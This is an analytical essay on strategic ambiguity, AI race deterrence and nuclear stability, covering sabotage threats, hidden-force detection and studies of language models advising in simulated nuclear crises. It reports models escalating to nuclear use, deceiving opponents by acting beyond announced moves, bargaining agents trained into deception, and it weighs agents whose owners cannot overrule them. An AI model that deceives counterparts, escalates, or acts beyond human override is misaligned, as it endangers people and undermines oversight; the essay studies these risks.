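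Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely. States can watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms can make up for a shortage of either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. The work is also spread over many companies and sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, since an agent checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

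False positives weaken deterrence as well as causing needless attacks. Suppose a state loses 20 units of value if it is sabotaged, and its rival would stop 80% of real bids but also attack 10% of harmless programmes. A bid that would gain G if it succeeded is worth 0.2 × G − 16 on average, while restraint is worth −2, so restraint is better as long as G is below 70. If the rival still stops 80% of real bids but attacks half of all harmless programmes, restraint is worth −10 and is better only if G is below 30, because it now protects a state much less from sabotage.

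| Real bids stopped | Harmless programmes attacked | Threat works if the gain is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 70 |
| 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 10% | 16 |

Inspections could reduce both errors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see it.

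Arnold notes that a state that is ahead also has a good reason to understate its progress, since looking weaker makes sabotage less likely. Wildeford and Delaney discuss a more deliberate use of opacity, in which the United States, instead of accepting MAIM, could protect its AI projects, commit itself to massive retaliation and make it hard for China to tell how advanced the projects were or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

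Concealment could make an AI project harder to sabotage, much as it protects a missile submarine. But the submarine protects a state's existing ability to retaliate, while a hidden AI project makes rivals fear what it may be able to do later. Iran's unfinished nuclear programme had the same disadvantage, because it made waiting look more dangerous to Iran's enemies without making an attack much riskier.

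Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States achieved dominance, and 30 by sabotaging the American project. If China knows that the chance of dominance is 20%, it expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it waits. If the United States hides its progress, China may know only that the chance is between 5% and 50%. A leader who plans for the worst will then expect to lose 50 by waiting, and will choose sabotage. In the model of American ambiguity over Taiwan, the same pessimism kept China from attacking because the worst case was American intervention, whereas here it is American dominance. If the United States threatened massive retaliation for sabotage, a pessimistic leader's choice would depend on whether retaliation or American dominance looked worse.

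### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the RAND collection that states can roughly estimate their rivals' computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are easy to spot. It is harder to find out who controls a data centre, what it is being used for and how good the developer's algorithms are.

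People can also test the models that companies release, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of these models are becoming harder to measure. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both of these leading American AI companies also have unreleased models far stronger than any they have released.

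The most detailed outside look at a leading company comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

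The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is ordinary commercial secrecy, perhaps with some concern for safety, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant it to deter anyone. But a foreign government would still have to guess at Anthropic's progress, as it would if the secrecy were strategic.

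More openness would not remove all the uncertainty. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A spy who stole everything METR saw would also have trouble interpreting it.

Anthropic's experience with its own warning threshold suggests that a red line for AI research would be hard to apply. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,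 but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two parties with access to the same private data could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, and a government enforcing a red line might have to make a similar judgement when deciding whether to start a war.

Full recursion would be a bigger change than the speed-up METR measured, so it might be easier to recognise. But a rival that waited until the change was unmistakable might have very little time left to respond.

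### A long period of doubt or a fast race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got or what those rivals will tolerate. Kreps points to the early nuclear era, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race could be safer because it would shorten this period of doubt, provided that the main players can follow each other's progress.

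Brundage worries about the speed of AI development. Companies in a hurry already spend less time testing their models before release, and governments might cut corners too. Cold War leaders had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways to talk to each other. With AI, the balance of power could change within weeks or months, and a state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

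Both could be right about the danger they describe. Suppose the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18%. Shortening it to four years cuts the total to about 4% if the yearly risk stays the same. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 6%, the total rises to about 22%. Making the period five times shorter therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk increases less than about fivefold.

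Kreps's argument also depends on moderate transparency, in which governments can use published tests, computing power and company disclosures to follow each other's progress. The evidence from November 2026 makes this harder to assume, because published tests cover models that the companies have already surpassed. Competition may partly explain the secrecy. Anthropic withheld evidence because it might have helped its competitors, and a faster race would give every company more reason to do the same.

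The two also disagreed about timing in 2025. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The acceleration METR found fits Brundage's forecast better. If it continues, governments may face a fast race whether they want one or not, and how much of it they can see will matter in practice.

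### Concealment and reassurance

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the same collection that a state that is ahead can protect its AI projects, threaten to retaliate against saboteurs or reassure its rivals, but he warns that these options can conflict. Concealment and deception make a project harder to attack, but openness may persuade a rival that it doesn't need to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centres vulnerable for this reason, which a state cannot do while also protecting them as well as possible.

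Mueller notes that an explicit red line can make a threat of retaliation more credible, but it has the usual drawback of letting a rival go right up to the line. Small, deniable attacks on AI projects are especially hard to deter because the attacker may expect to stay anonymous.

Mueller also stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if it is wrong. A state could attack a project that was far from success if it thought the project was about to give its rival lasting dominance. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. This will be difficult for the American government, because AI companies have more influence over public expectations than it does and attract investment by raising them. China might not want to attack in any case, if it expected to copy American advances and put them to better use.

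In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. This would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power. A government that planned to abuse that power would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to reassure rivals. Even a sincere promise might not last, since new leaders may abandon it and power may change the leaders who made it.

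But rivals are unlikely to be that certain. They may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use that dominance against them. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make the task easier.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States came to dominate it and 20 if it attacked first to prevent this. It would attack if it put the chance of domination above 20%. If it were certain that the United States would gain the power to dominate it, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of that power being used was below 20%. But suppose the rival sees a 70% chance that such power is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it first. The chance that the United States gets the power is then 42%, so it only has to persuade the rival that the chance of its using the power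 is below about 48%. If the rival initially put that chance at 60%, modest reassurance would be enough.

Uncertainty could help keep the peace between rival AI programmes, but the most helpful doubts are about what AI can do, and those don't require secrecy. Concealing an AI project could weaken these doubts by leading rivals to suspect that it is further along than it is. The doubts may also fade as AI improves, so they might not keep reassuring rivals.

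Patell and Guest suggest some familiar measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, and some more speculative ones. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if America broke its promises. But a country with powerful enough AI might find the loss trivial, or be able to seize the chips.

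Rivals would also want proof that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not be used against them, and that the United States had no others. Patell and Guest consider both claims extremely difficult to verify, and the second will be harder to believe because American companies already keep stronger models unreleased. An inspection thorough enough to settle the matter might also reveal how to build better AI, which is the kind of information Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was complying with the rules, but they call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspectors.

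## AI that detects hidden forces and AI that reads unclear threats

A government that promised never to dominate its rivals with AI could still alarm them by using AI to look for their submarines. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles deter because a rival can't count on finding and destroying them all. They also let a government wait during a crisis, because it will still be able to retaliate later.

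### Finding what a rival has hidden

AI could weaken this protection by noticing patterns that people miss. Submarines are detected mainly by sound, and software could compare faint noises from many underwater microphones. It could also search satellite images for missile launchers, or use their past movements to predict where they are likely to hide. AI could also combine different kinds of sensor readings, which is called sensor fusion.

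An attacker would need all this to work almost perfectly. Suppose the attacker values a strike that destroys every weapon at 10, and counts a strike that leaves even one submarine able to retaliate as a loss of 990. Attacking then has a positive expected value only if the chance that a submarine survives is below 1%. If the rival has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 34%. Even with a 99% chance against each, it is about 4%.

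In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is doubtful about a disarming strike because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned on the same day. Nobody can rehearse such a strike realistically, so the attacker has no good way to estimate its chance of success. Simulations would rest on many assumptions, and it would be hard to tell whether a forecast that looked better was more accurate.

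The defender can also make its forces harder to find. It can move them at random, and AI can't predict random moves without information it has no way to get. It can also build decoys. If a state hides 20 launchers among 180 decoys, and the attacker's software has only a 5% chance of mistaking each real launcher for a decoy, the software has a 36% chance of recognising all 20.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Geist also expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective, according to *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025). His claim about computers needs some caution, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in particular cases. For example, finding a navy's submarines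 could be easy if they followed the same routes every month.

The 34% figure also assumes that the submarines' fates are independent. A breakthrough in detection might expose all four at once. If the new method has a 90% chance of finding all four and a 10% chance of finding none, the chance that any survive is only 10%. That is still far above 1%, but a country with a single submarine at sea has much less protection than Fearon suggests. His conclusion applies to states that have taken care to make their forces survivable.

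### Fear of being found

Because testing is impossible, the defender can't be sure that its submarines are still hidden either. A navy that had learned to track them would probably keep quiet, because an announcement would prompt countermeasures. Lonergan notes that this incentive for secrecy makes military AI hard to use for signalling. The defender may therefore fear a capability that its rival doesn't have.

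Ellsberg's critical risk shows why this fear matters. In the earlier example, the Soviet Union valued striking first at −60 and being struck first at −80, so its critical risk was 75%, meaning it would strike only if it thought an American attack at least that likely. Suppose it would value being struck first at −160 if its hidden submarines had been exposed. Believing they might be exposed would then lower its critical risk, even if they were actually safe. If it is certain of exposure, the critical risk falls to 60/160, or 37.5%. If it sees an even chance of exposure, the expected value of being struck first is −120 and the critical risk is 50%.

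Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a surprise nuclear attack just because detection has improved. He worries more about two states that fear each other's first strike in a severe crisis. In the example of the four submarines, a 34% chance that one survives makes a peacetime attack absurd. But if the attacker comes to believe that its rival is about to strike, and that waiting would mean an average loss of 500, attacking is better whenever the chance of a survivor is below 51%. A frightened government could therefore be tempted to attack even if its sensors were far too unreliable for a planned war.

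States would also respond to the threat of detection, sometimes in dangerous ways. Fearon mentions hiding warheads on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the rival's own country. A warhead smuggled into the rival's country would preserve the ability to retaliate, but if the rival found it, it would look like preparation for an attack. Missiles could carry instructions that need no further contact after launch. Submarines could also patrol inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, which seems less alarming. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

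AI might make attackers more cautious if it let each side break into the other's military computers, because neither could then be confident that its own complicated operations would work. Fearon says this could be "a mild force for peace" if the two sides are about equally vulnerable. The uncertainty would be less reassuring if it made a state doubt its ability to retaliate.

### Language models in simulated crises

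Leaders may also use AI to interpret what a rival says. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

Early experiments were discouraging. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

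In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which models could build reputations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions didn't have to match their announcements. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of accidental escalation, and only the side responsible knew when it had happened.

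In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, a model threatened an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini chose an all-out attack once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing.

The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that made concessions would probably lose. The models also had nothing like a leader's reasons to fear nuclear war. The games are therefore better evidence of how models read each other than of how often they would use nuclear weapons.

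In one exchange, GPT-5.2 warned Claude that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons, a threat about as vague as the promise of "appropriate action" in the Taiwan Relations Act. Claude made a limited nuclear strike that same turn and wrote privately about demonstrating the "hollowness" of its opponent's pretensions. GPT-5.2's record may have mattered more than its wording. The model made 241 conditional threats over the tournament and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34.

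Across all the games, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of conditional threats. After tactical nuclear use, it did so 14% or 18% of the time, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. Payne concludes that threats and nuclear strikes rarely deterred opponents. But the low rates don't show that the threats had no effect, because the study doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, and models probably made most threats when a crisis was already getting worse.

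The models also deceived each other in different ways. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70% of its moves in the middle range, where nuclear use began. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini kept to its announcements only half the time and often described its unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini won 4 of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won 8. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may have encouraged Gemini's unpredictability.

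Deadlines coincided with the biggest change in behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be separated from that of the scenarios. In one of these scenarios, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive.

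That scenario resembles the feared exposure of submarines. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude noted "significant gaps" in its intelligence, began by offering to return to the starting positions, and eventually won. Given the same warning, a government might wait or start a war depending on which of these models advised it.

Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude that rated each other credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, the difference could easily come from the models rather than credibility.

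### Unstable advice

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 written scenarios, varying the country the models were advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose either nuclear use or a nuclear threat in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model.

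This figure isn't directly comparable to nuclear use in 95% of games, because Payne's average game contained about 31 decisions. A 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would give about a 47% chance over the whole game. The format probably accounts for most of the remaining difference, since Jensen and colleagues posed single questions, while Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating.

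Jensen and colleagues also put each question to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear choices averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies.

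The language and wording of a prompt can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. In a simulated dispute over Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. A government that relied heavily on such a model could become unpredictable without meaning to.

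People are not always steady either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that human participants, like the models, chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. But models seem to have particular trouble with the situations and threats that ambiguity produces. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 war in the Middle East, using only what was known at each moment. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politically ambiguous situations involving many actors. In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

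### How to test ambiguity itself

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave models two versions of the same crisis, one with a clear threat and one with a vague threat, and no other published crisis simulation with language models seems to have done so. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) tests how well models use "strategic ambiguity", but its crises concern corporate public relations. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lists unequal information as one subject that similar experiments could explore.

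In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran a comparison of this kind with people. They asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft, then a version that explicitly threatened a nuclear response. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% to 56%. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%.

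The explicit threat therefore deterred more, but it also made people more willing to arm. Respondents saw Russia as more threatening, and their support rose for a large increase in defence spending and fell for nuclear disarmament. A vague threat may deter less but also provoke less of a build-up.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of clear wording. Everyone read the vague version first, and the explicit version added that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Some of the difference may come from that confirmation.

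A test with language models could avoid these problems and separate a known risk from Ellsberg ambiguity. Suppose a model plays an attacker that gains 20 if nobody responds and loses 80 if somebody does, so it should attack if the chance of a response is below 20%. Some runs would give that chance as exactly 15%, and others as somewhere between 5% and 25%. If the model attacks in the first case but holds back in the second, vagueness has deterred it when a known risk did not. A second pair, 25% against a range of 15% to 35%, would show whether vagueness can also encourage an attack. Runs with no threat would provide the comparison missing from Payne's study.

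The experimenters should record arming and small provocations as well as attacks. They would also need many runs, because a model's answer to the same question often varies. Reliably telling an attack rate of 40% from one of 50% takes nearly 400 runs of each version. The results would apply only to the models tested, so someone would have to repeat the experiment as new models came out.

### Rules that a rival can read

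Lonergan points out that even engineers often can't trace how a model reached its answer. Other AI agents might follow rules simple enough for a rival to inspect. Strategic ambiguity could survive even then, because a rule can leave the agent's action partly to chance, so a rival who knows the rule still wouldn't know exactly what the agent was going to do.

Suppose an agent publishes a rule that it will retaliate against any attack with probability 0.3. With the payoffs from the first example, where an attacker gains 10 if there is no response and loses 40 if there is, an attack is worth −5 on average. The attacker holds back even though it has read the whole rule, because it knows the odds of retaliation but not whether it will happen. This would be a practical version of Benson's patron that publicly commits itself to a chance of intervening. It also resembles Schelling's threat that leaves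 something to chance, except that the risk comes from a deliberate random draw instead of an accident.

The draw has to be unpredictable. Computers often calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and a rival that can read both the value and the rule can work out the result. It would then attack in the 70% of cases where it saw that no response was coming. The agent would need a physical source of randomness, and should make the draw only after an attack.

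The agent's owner must also be unable or unwilling to overrule it. If the draw requires retaliation that would hurt the owner, the owner has a reason to switch the agent off, and a rival will ignore the rule if it expects this. Taking the decision away from humans makes the threat more believable. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, people rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would make the final decision than when Putin would.

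But as Lonergan notes, a system that humans can't easily call off also makes reassurance harder, because a rival that holds back can't be sure of being left alone. In the British surveys, members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, though members of parliament did not.

Two observers who can read the same rule can't hold opposite beliefs about it. So a patron whose rule is readable can't make its challenger expect it to fight while its protégé expects to be abandoned. It could instead publish a rule with two probabilities, such as a 90% chance of intervening after an unprovoked attack and 10% after a provocation. Both sides would know the probabilities but could still disagree about which one applied to a disputed incident, because they can't tell from the rule what the patron will believe about the facts.

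A rival with a copy of a model might learn a good deal about it even if nobody can read its reasoning. The rival could run the same crisis thousands of times and count how often the model retaliated. That would remove the Ellsberg ambiguity, because the rival would know the odds of retaliation, though not the outcome of any single crisis. But the estimate would hold only for the conditions tested. Someone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaved in the games with deadlines.

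### Choosing what to reveal

Agents that can read each other's rules could also share secrets conditionally. One could reveal a fact that would help avoid a war, but only to an agent whose rule prevents it from exploiting that fact.

In Fearon's dispute over $100, war is worth $30 to the taker, $30 to a weak victim and $45 to a tough one. If the taker sees a 25% chance that the victim is tough, it demands $70. A tough victim would reject that demand, so the taker faces a 25% risk of war and gets $60 on average. Suppose a tough victim can prove its toughness only by showing its shelters and supplies. The taker could then target them, which would lower the value of war to the victim to $25 and let the taker demand $75. The tough victim therefore stays silent, and the 25% risk of war remains.

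Now suppose the taker's agent adopts a rule that the victim's agent can read. The taker's agent will demand only $52 from a victim that proves it is tough, whatever else it learns, and $70 from any other victim. A tough victim now gains by proving it is tough, since it keeps $48 instead of fighting for $45. The weak victim keeps $30, as before. The taker's average rises to $65.50, and there is no war.

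For this to work, the victim's agent has to be able to read the taker's rule and know that the taker is really running it. It also has to know that no human official will copy the locations of the shelters. If both sides trusted it, a mediator like the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested could announce whether the victim had proved its case and nothing else.

Unverified claims would be a poor substitute for proof. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training language models to get better results in bargaining made them deceptive. The rule in the example would be useless if the taker believed a weak victim who claimed to be tough.

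Agents may also do better if they reveal only part of what they know. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in trade, bargaining and auctions. In one bargaining test, a buyer and a seller knew only whether any price would benefit them both. In another, each also knew exactly what the deal was worth to the other. Knowing the exact values lowered Grok 4.7's score for reaching balanced agreements from 0.71 to 0.17, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

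More worryingly, the gains from trade in the auctions fell from about 95% of the maximum to 64% when Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew everyone's exact values and not just how they ranked. Buyers and sellers who could have profited from a deal named prices too far apart to make one. A failed sale is much less serious than a war, and none of these agents faced a threat. Still, two governments using AI negotiators in a crisis might do better to establish that an acceptable settlement exists before revealing exactly how little each would accept.
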